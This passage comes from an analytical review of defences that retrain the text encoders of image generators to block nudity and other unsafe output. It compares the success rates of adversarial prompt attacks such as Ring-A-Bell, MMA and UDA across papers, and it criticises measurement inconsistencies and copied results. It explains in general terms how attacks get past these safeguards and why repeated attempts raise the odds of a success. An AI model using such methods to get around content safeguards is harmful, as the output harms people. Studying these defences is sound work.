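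TEA's lead over DES is much larger here than on the older generator. A likely reason is that a prompt's unsafe content can reach the generator through any of the three encoders, so a method has to work on all of them. However, the comparison depends on how well *TEA* tuned DES for encoders this different from the original.

TEA's average is also over six times higher than on Stable Diffusion v1.4, even though the undefended generator is less than half as vulnerable. These prompts are reused, so a new search against the three encoders would probably succeed more often.

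The researchers then tested two of the trained encoders in FLUX.1-dev, a generator from another company, without further training. The average attack success rate fell from 66.24% to 24.51%, compared with 31.78% for DES. Some of the remaining detections were of clothed people, so the true rate is probably lower, but the result again suggests that an encoder protects best with the generator it was designed for.

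### Concepts other than nudity

Ahn and Jung adapted DES to a broader range of content by adding 8,931 prompt pairs about violence and illegal activity and replacing the word "nudity" in the neutralisation loss with "nudity, blood, politics". On six non-sexual categories of I2P, the share of pictures that Q16 flagged fell from 30.06% to 1.88%. The share for AdvUnlearn was 5.13%, but this was probably the same encoder as in the nudity test, with no training on these categories, because its image-quality scores are identical in both tests.

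DES's 1.88% is suspiciously low, since a defence that changed only the unsafe part of an image should leave most of Q16's false positives on I2P in place. DES may achieve this partly by generating images unrelated to the prompt.

Those were ordinary prompts. Yin and colleagues ran UDA against S-GRACE encoders that they had trained to remove violence and illegal activity:

| Concept | UDA success, no defence | UDA success, S-GRACE |
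|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 100% | 12.68% |
| Violence | 100% | 37.62% |
| Illegal activity | 96.94% | 73.47% |

They suggest that violence and illegal activity have a more complex structure than nudity. This makes sense, because nudity is a fairly specific visual feature, whereas illegal activity ranges from drug dealing to burglary and may look no different from a legal scene. Nearly all the strong results above concern nudity, so they can't be assumed to hold for other NSFW content.

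### Filtering prompts instead

A developer can also check each prompt before generation instead of changing the encoder. Ahn and Jung tested several filters on four published sets of adversarial prompts. On average, Microsoft's commercial filter missed 40.18% of the prompts, OpenAI's missed 30.32%, Latent Guard, which works on embeddings, missed 27.90%, and GuardT2I missed only 5.86%. GuardT2I uses a language model to interpret the prompt's embedding, so it can still detect a prompt that looks like gibberish but has an unsafe embedding.

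These percentages are shares of prompts rather than of generated images. Some prompts that a filter misses would not produce an unsafe image, so the filters may be somewhat better than a direct comparison with DES suggests.

HySAC's hyperbolic space could also allow another kind of filter, which would flag any prompt beyond a certain distance from the origin. But the classifier results reported with HySAC so far cover only images.

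Sanitising means repairing a suspicious prompt instead of rejecting it. SAFREE edits the prompt's embedding when it comes too close to an unsafe concept. In Ahn and Jung's test, 44.31% of the adversarial prompts still worked against SAFREE, more than against Safe-CLIP. *TEA* reports that SAFREE adds about 50% to the generation time of every picture, whereas a fine-tuned encoder adds no time after training. A filter or sanitiser protects only while it is switched on, so it suits a hosted service better than a model that people download.

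### The detail that robust encoders lose

By the usual measures, DES seems to do little harm to image generation. Ahn and Jung reported a slightly better FID than undefended Stable Diffusion's (15.44 compared with 16.57). The CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, was only about one point lower (25.52 compared with 26.46).

In their 2026 paper on the "illusion of high utility", Yousaf and colleagues argue that these measures miss the damage. FID is calculated without the prompts, so a realistic picture of the wrong thing can still score well. The CLIP score is calculated with the prompt, but CLIP is poor at counting and at tracking which colour belongs to which object.

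The evaluation used TIFA and GenEval, which both test whether pictures contain the right objects. TIFA has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions about the resulting pictures, such as how many dogs there are or whether the book is blue.

| | No defence | AdvUnlearn | DES |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 17.23 | 20.67 | 16.23 |
| CLIP score | 26.5 | 23.9 | 25.5 |
| TIFA, overall | 76.3 | 63.1 | 71.6 |
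| TIFA, food | 84.1 | 68.7 | 71.1 |
| TIFA, counting | 63.6 | 44.5 | 59.3 |
| GenEval, two objects | 34.9 | 20.5 | 30.1 |

DES loses nearly 5 points on TIFA overall and 13 on food, which is unrelated to nudity. AdvUnlearn loses 13 points overall and 19 on counting. Both lose more on long prompts. On 100 prompts averaging 66 words, the undefended model scored 56.1, DES 44.5 and AdvUnlearn 34.0.

Losing detail does not by itself make an encoder robust. Yousaf and colleagues' version of Safe-CLIP scored 60.1 on TIFA, lower than either of the other methods, and let through far more attacks. Robustness depends at least as much on how a method changes the embedding space as on how strongly it changes it.

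Neither TEA nor SafeText has been tested this way. TEA's CLIP score on COCO captions was 30.72, compared with 31.45 for the undefended model, 30.48 for DES and 29.17 for AdvUnlearn. TEA's score is close to that of DES, but DES also looked harmless by this measure. Doubling TEA's weight on preservation improved image quality but raised MMA's success rate from 1.20% to 11.20%.

### Why detail disappears, and a partial repair

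The protective terms in AdvUnlearn, DES and TEA check harmless prompts one at a time, and none checks whether different prompts stay different from one another. Yousaf and colleagues think this causes the problem, and they measured it in two ways on harmless prompts.

Spread is the average squared distance of the embeddings from their mean, after scaling every embedding to length 1. Two embeddings at right angles have a spread of 0.5. If fine-tuning narrows the angle to 60 degrees, the spread falls to 0.25, and the generator has a smaller difference by which to distinguish them. DES kept 80% of the original spread and AdvUnlearn kept about 71%.

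The other measure compares a prompt's nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning. It divides the number of neighbours that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. If three of five neighbours stay the same, the two lists contain seven different prompts, and the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. DES scored 0.52 and AdvUnlearn 0.50.

Within DES, the subjects whose embeddings shrank together the most also lost the most detail. The correlation was −0.86 for spread and −0.90 for neighbours, and food was among the worst on both. These correlations come from a few subject categories in one model, so they are suggestive at best. A better test is to prevent the changes and see whether the detail comes back.

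SAGE (Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization) does this by adding two losses to DES. One applies whenever the spread falls below the original encoder's. The other preserves the relative similarities of each harmless prompt's 15 nearest neighbours.

| | TIFA | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.3 | 67.6% |
| DES | 71.6 | 1.0% |
| DES with the spread loss | 74.5 | 1.1% |
| DES with the neighbour loss | 76.0 | 1.7% |
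| SAGE (both) | 75.4 | 1.2% |

Most of the lost detail comes back, and robustness to these prompts barely drops. SAGE also scored 53.0 on the long prompts, close to the undefended model's score. The neighbour loss alone recovers more detail than both losses together, which suggests that scrambled neighbourhoods cause more of the damage than reduced spread does.

Restoring the original structure can also restore the concept. With an early version of the neighbour loss, Ring-A-Bell's success rate was 14.0%. Yousaf and colleagues reduced it to 2.8% by adding the nudity direction to the harmless embeddings before comparing them, much as DES's safe loss does.

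SAGE's robustness depends on the number of neighbours. Ring-A-Bell succeeded 15.9% of the time with five neighbours, 2.8% with 15, 7.5% with 20 and 11.2% with 25. There is no obvious reason why 15 should work best, and the researchers chose it using the same 107 Ring-A-Bell prompts that appear in their final results. The reported figure may therefore overstate SAGE's robustness, and a new set of prompts would be a fairer test.

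They did try one fresh attack, U3-Attack, which uses the weights to search for wording whose embedding matches that of an unsafe phrase. It succeeded 84.5% of the time with no defence, 6.8% against AdvUnlearn and 1.3% against SAGE, as judged by Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker. U3-Attack works through the text encoder, and these encoders already resist that kind of attack well. UDA, which also uses the generator and succeeds against DES 18% of the time, would be a harder test for SAGE.

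SAGE did less well on Stable Diffusion v2.1, where the average attack success rate was 12.2% and Ring-A-Bell's was 30.8%. The TIFA score fell from 79.1 to 75.7.

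## How attack success is measured and why published figures disagree

Published results for Safe-CLIP can differ by a factor of two or more on what looks like the same test. Some teams retrained the encoder, but much of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up and scored their tests.

### Three results for one search test

In their search test, Poppi and colleagues mixed 1,000 nude photographs from NudeNet's data with 10,000 ordinary web pictures, and they ran a second version with SMID's pictures. Two later papers repeated both. The table shows how often an unsafe caption retrieved an unsafe photograph first:

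| Unsafe top results | Poppi and colleagues | Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues | Yousaf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet's data, CLIP | 57.1% | 21.8% | 99.6% |
| NudeNet's data, Safe-CLIP | 8.4% | 7.4% | 43.1% |
| SMID, CLIP | 47.8% | 44.8% | 97.0% |
| SMID, Safe-CLIP | 16.7% | 16.6% | 26.6% |

(The middle column is converted from the share of safe results.)

CLIP's score on the nude photographs ranges from 21.8% to 99.6% across the three papers. All three use unmodified CLIP as the baseline, so the variation must come from differences in the tests, not from retraining.

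The choice of captions probably explains the gap between the first two columns. Poppi and colleagues searched for nude photographs using only captions from the sexual and nudity categories, whereas Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues used all 5,000 unsafe captions in ViSU's test split. ViSU is balanced across twenty categories, so only about a tenth of those captions concern sex or nudity. If the sex and nudity captions still retrieved a nude photograph 57.1% of the time, the others would have to do so about 18% of the time to give an overall figure of 21.8%, which seems plausible for captions about theft, blood or abuse.

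The two papers' results barely differ on SMID, which supports this explanation. The original SMID test already used captions from the other eighteen categories, so switching to all twenty changed the queries very little.

The third column is harder to explain. Yousaf and colleagues also used 10,000 web pictures, but they don't state how many unsafe photographs they added or which captions they chose. More unsafe photographs would raise the score, but probably not by enough. If each nude photograph has the same fixed advantage over each ordinary picture, the original 57.1% implies that a nude photograph is about 13 times as likely as an ordinary picture to come first, and reaching 99.6% would take roughly 187,000 nude photographs. This model is crude, but it suggests something else changed too.

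The third test was not simply harder, either. Using photographs to retrieve captions, Yousaf and colleagues found a higher share of unsafe results for CLIP than the original paper did (94.1% compared with 65.6%), but a lower share for Safe-CLIP (13.0% compared with 28.8%). Their Safe-CLIP was a copy retrained with a tenth of the original learning rate and smaller batches, which may explain part of the difference.

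### Two I2P averages

The same two papers report different rates of unsafe images when Stable Diffusion v1.4 is given I2P prompts and uses Safe-CLIP's text encoder. Poppi and colleagues found 22.2%, and Yousaf and colleagues found 16.1% with their retrained copy of Safe-CLIP.

Poppi and colleagues averaged over all prompts, so categories with more prompts counted for more, while Yousaf and colleagues weighted all seven categories equally. Equal weighting would raise Poppi and colleagues' figure to 24.0%, widening the gap between the two results.

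The papers also used different detectors. Poppi and colleagues ran both NudeNet and Q16 on every image. Yousaf and colleagues used NudeNet for the sexual category and Q16 for the other six. The largest disagreement is in the sexual category, where a later paper from Yousaf's group, on the "illusion of high utility" in safety methods, provides a third set of results:

| I2P, sexual prompts | No defence | Safe-CLIP | SafeR-CLIP |
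|---|---|---|---|
| Poppi and colleagues | 24.8% | 15.9% | not tested |
| Yousaf and colleagues, *SafeR-CLIP* | 24.6% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| The later "illusion" paper | 34.3% | 24.0% | 17.9% |

SafeR-CLIP's rate is more than twelve times higher in the later paper than in the one that introduced it. A change in what counts as nudity could explain this pattern. If fine-tuning mostly turns explicit pictures into milder ones, a detector that flags only explicit pictures will find almost nothing, while a looser one will still flag many. The undefended model's rate would change less, since many of its pictures are explicit enough for either detector to flag.

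Retraining may still explain some of the gap between the two original averages. In the *ShieldCLIP* paper, the Safe-CLIP group retested its own encoder on I2P and found 21.8%, very close to the first result.

### New measurements and copied ones

The rates for MMA, an attack that imitates the embedding of an explicit prompt, differ even more. Ahn and Jung found that it succeeded against Safe-CLIP 21.21% of the time, compared with 52.10% in *TEA*. The two papers tested nine of the same defences:

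| Defence | MMA, Ahn and Jung | MMA, *TEA* | Ring-A-Bell, both papers | P4D, both papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP | 21.21% | 52.10% | 65.42% | 50.37% |
| ESD | 8.50% | 45.60% | 26.17% | 26.10% |
| UCE | 33.30% | 75.50% | 21.50% | 33.09% |
| SPM | 65.05% | 85.60% | 91.59% | 71.32% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 59.20% | 87.20% | 97.20% | 62.50% |
| SAFREE | 41.20% | 41.20% | 76.64% | 48.90% |
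| GLoCE | 3.80% | 3.80% | 0.00% | 5.51% |
| SalUn | 3.20% | 3.20% | 3.74% | 5.15% |
| AdvUnlearn | 2.10% | 2.10% | 0.93% | 1.10% |

All eighteen Ring-A-Bell and P4D results in *TEA* match Ahn and Jung's to two decimal places, although Ahn and Jung used Stable Diffusion v1.5 and *TEA* lists v1.4. Separate runs on different versions would almost never match so exactly. *TEA* almost certainly copied these results without saying so, so the agreement isn't a replication. The "illusion" paper is better evidence because its P4D rate of 57.7% is clearly a separate measurement, although its Ring-A-Bell rate is also 65.4%, which could be a coincidence or another copied figure.

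Four of the nine MMA results match as well, so *TEA*'s MMA column probably mixes copied and newer figures. This affects the ranking. Safe-CLIP resists MMA much better than SAFREE in Ahn and Jung's test but less well in *TEA*, which uses the old rate for SAFREE but not for Safe-CLIP.

A difference in NudeNet's threshold may explain why Safe-CLIP's MMA rate more than doubled. The generator version probably doesn't, since the "illusion" paper used v1.4 and found 25.2%. *TEA* counts an MMA image as a success if NudeNet's confidence is above 0.45, but requires 0.6 for the other attacks. Ahn and Jung's main text gives no threshold. If they used 0.6, the threshold could explain the whole gap only if about 31% of Safe-CLIP's images had their strongest detection between 0.45 and 0.6. That is a lot of images for such a narrow range, so the papers may also have counted different body parts. Scoring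 one set of images at both thresholds would show how much the threshold matters.

Safe-CLIP's average attack success rate is 37.28% in Ahn and Jung's paper and 55.96% in *TEA*. Nearly half of the difference arises because *TEA* leaves out SneakyPrompt, the least successful attack against Safe-CLIP. Ahn and Jung's average would be 45.67% over the three attacks that both papers use.

The papers also disagree about DES, Ahn and Jung's own defence, on the newer generator FLUX.1. Ahn and Jung found that Ring-A-Bell succeeded against it 11.21% of the time, while *TEA* reports 65.82%. The two papers seem to have used different prompts. Ahn and Jung's percentages are consistent with sets of 107 Ring-A-Bell and 272 P4D prompts, whereas *TEA*'s FLUX.1 percentages are consistent with sets of 79 and 121. Training may also contribute to the gap, since Ahn and Jung trained FLUX.1's encoders for their test,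 whereas *TEA* reused its Stable Diffusion 3.5 encoders and may have done the same with DES.

### What counts as a success

A single paper can use different NudeNet settings for different attacks. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) follows the conventions of earlier work for each attack. For Ring-A-Bell, it uses an older version of NudeNet and counts only exposed genitals, anuses and female breasts. For MMA, P4D and UDA, it uses a newer version with a threshold of 0.45 and also counts buttocks and male breasts. A picture of a shirtless man can therefore count as a success for MMA but not for Ring-A-Bell. This makes comparisons between attacks unreliable, though it doesn't distort comparisons between defences against the same attack.

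Other papers count detected body parts instead of images. I2P totals vary even without a defence: 809 in *Selective Amnesia* (2023), 674 in *Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), 646 in *SafeDiffusion-R1* and 851 in Ahn and Jung's paper, which used the slightly later v1.5. Individual categories can differ more than the totals. *Selective Amnesia* reports 295 detections of female breasts, while Ahn and Jung report 196. *Selective Amnesia* also reports, from a manual check of images, that NudeNet often got the person's gender wrong, so the split between male and female body parts is not very reliable.

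Counting exposed body parts can make a defence look much better than counting unsafe pictures does. *Detect-and-Guide* (2025) reports that the strong version of Safe Latent Diffusion reduced the body parts found in Ring-A-Bell images from 3,279 to 1,864 (43%). In Ahn and Jung's test, the same defence lowered Ring-A-Bell's success rate only from 98.13% to 97.20%, a difference of one prompt out of 107. The tests may have used different prompts, but the results are compatible because removing two of four exposed body parts from a picture halves the count and still leaves the picture unsafe.

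Violence has no equivalent of NudeNet. Ahn and Jung used Q16 for it, while *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes asking GPT-4o whether a picture might be offensive, threatening or likely to cause anxiety. Those criteria could arguably include nonviolent pictures, such as one of a thunderstorm.

The LLaVA tests show how much the choice of judge can matter. Using GPT-3.5 as the judge, Poppi and colleagues found that 62.6% of descriptions of nude photographs were NSFW with CLIP and 26.7% with Safe-CLIP. Yousaf and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and found 75.5% and 31.5%. Both groups also measured toxicity with the same automatic tool and got similar scores, 38.6 and 36.2 with CLIP and 16.5 and 16.4 with Safe-CLIP. The descriptions were therefore probably similar, and Llama 3.1 was the stricter judge. Safe-CLIP reduced the NSFW rate by 57%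 under GPT-3.5 and 58% under Llama 3.1, so the relative improvement was much more stable than the rates.

### Detector errors in both directions

NudeNet sometimes flags clothed people. *TEA* examined FLUX pictures that NudeNet had counted as successful attacks on the paper's encoder, and found clothed people with bare shoulders, midriffs or upper chests. It then scored the same pictures with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge whether an image is safe.

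| FLUX pictures flagged | NudeNet | LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|
| MMA, no defence | 67.90% | 11.50% |
| MMA, TEA | 12.20% | 0.30% |
| Ring-A-Bell, no defence | 72.15% | 46.84% |
| Ring-A-Bell, TEA | 48.10% | 16.46% |

The gap is too large to ignore, but it doesn't show that LlavaGuard is right, since LlavaGuard may be missing real nudity. Nobody labelled the full set by hand, so the true rates could lie anywhere between the two columns, or even outside that range.

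Detectors also miss unsafe pictures. Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues ran several of them on nude photographs from NudeNet's data. NudeNet itself missed 8.8%, and Q16 missed 71.5%, which makes Q16 a poor choice for measuring nudity on its own. On a mixed set of safe and unsafe pictures, NudeNet missed 24.6% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe ones. (The mixed-set error rates are rough, because some of the accuracies reported next to them are arithmetically impossible.)

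The two kinds of error don't cancel out. If p is the true share of unsafe pictures, s the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of safe pictures that it wrongly flags, then

reported rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

NudeNet's error rates on the mixed set would understate high attack success rates and overstate low ones. A true rate of 60% would be reported as 47%, and a true rate of 1% as 5.2%.

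These error rates vary between sets of pictures. AdvUnlearn and DES often score below 2%, which would be impossible if NudeNet wrongly flagged 4.5% of their harmless pictures. The detector has little to misclassify when a defence replaces people with foxes or landscapes. Error rates also depend on how explicit the pictures are. *Safe Text-to-Image Generation* reports that a filter on finished pictures was the best existing defence against Ring-A-Bell, and attributes this to the attack's pictures being more explicit than I2P's and so easier to detect.

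### Reused prompts and fresh attacks

Most of the attack results come from fixed lists of prompts that researchers had optimised against other models, not against the defence at hand.

Ahn and Jung's tests of two defences show how misleading fixed prompt lists can be. GLoCE adds small modules to the generator that switch on when they detect the unwanted concept, while SalUn retrains the generator itself. Across four fixed lists, attacks succeeded an average of 2.93% of the time against GLoCE and 3.02% against SalUn. UDA, which optimises its prompts against the defended model, succeeded 64.08% of the time against GLoCE and 24.65% against SalUn. GLoCE may have done worse because UDA can find prompts that don't switch on its modules.

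Fresh attacks are harder to compare between papers because their success depends on how long the search runs and how well the researchers set it up. A failure might mean only that the attacker stopped the search too early.

### One success in many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

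If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With three hundred attempts, it is about 95%. Even at 0.52%, DES's average on the fixed lists, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is about 41%.

Real attempts may not be independent. A 1% success rate could mean that every prompt works once in a hundred tries, because the generator starts from different random noise each time. It could also mean that one prompt in a hundred always works and the others never do. Repeating a single prompt a hundred times would give a 63% chance of at least one success in the first case and a 1% chance in the second. Trying a hundred different prompts would be a good strategy in both cases.

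Poppi and colleagues generated five images for each I2P prompt but reported only the average share of unsafe images, 22.2% for Safe-CLIP, and not the share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe image. That share of prompts would be about 22% if each prompt always or never produced unsafe images, and about 71% if all prompts were equally risky.

Small test sets add more uncertainty. *TEA* reports a 0.00% success rate for Ring-A-Bell on Stable Diffusion v1.4, in a test that seems to have used 107 prompts. The true rate could still be as high as 2.8% at the 95% confidence level, which would give 25 attempts about an even chance of at least one success. False positives matter here too, since a defence's only recorded failure may be a harmless image, such as a person in a swimsuit, that was misclassified as NSFW.

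### Which systems and content the tests cover

Nearly all of this evidence concerns one encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, and Stable Diffusion v1.4 or v1.5. Poppi and colleagues tested a larger encoder in Stable Diffusion v2.0, but without adversarial prompts. The published attacks on Safe-CLIP all used the 1.x generators or the related image-editing model. Only a few tests used Stable Diffusion 3.5 or FLUX, and they all examined other defences. These generators combine several text encoders, so results for a single repaired CLIP encoder may not apply to them.

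Newer chatbots have had little testing. Yousaf and colleagues applied SafeR-CLIP's method to SigLIP and installed the result in LLaVA-OneVision, a more recent relative of LLaVA. The share of unsafe descriptions of NudeNet's photographs fell from 19.6% to 9.4%, while scores on three general tests dropped by an average of 3.6%. They didn't try altered images or other attacks.

The tests also focus heavily on nudity, partly because NudeNet makes it easy to measure. Almost every attack in this literature targets sexual content or nudity, which are only two of Safe-CLIP's twenty categories. Ahn and Jung's comparison on I2P's non-sexual prompts left out Safe-CLIP, the only encoder in their study developed to cover all twenty categories. No published test seems to have optimised prompts against Safe-CLIP for violence, hate or drug use.
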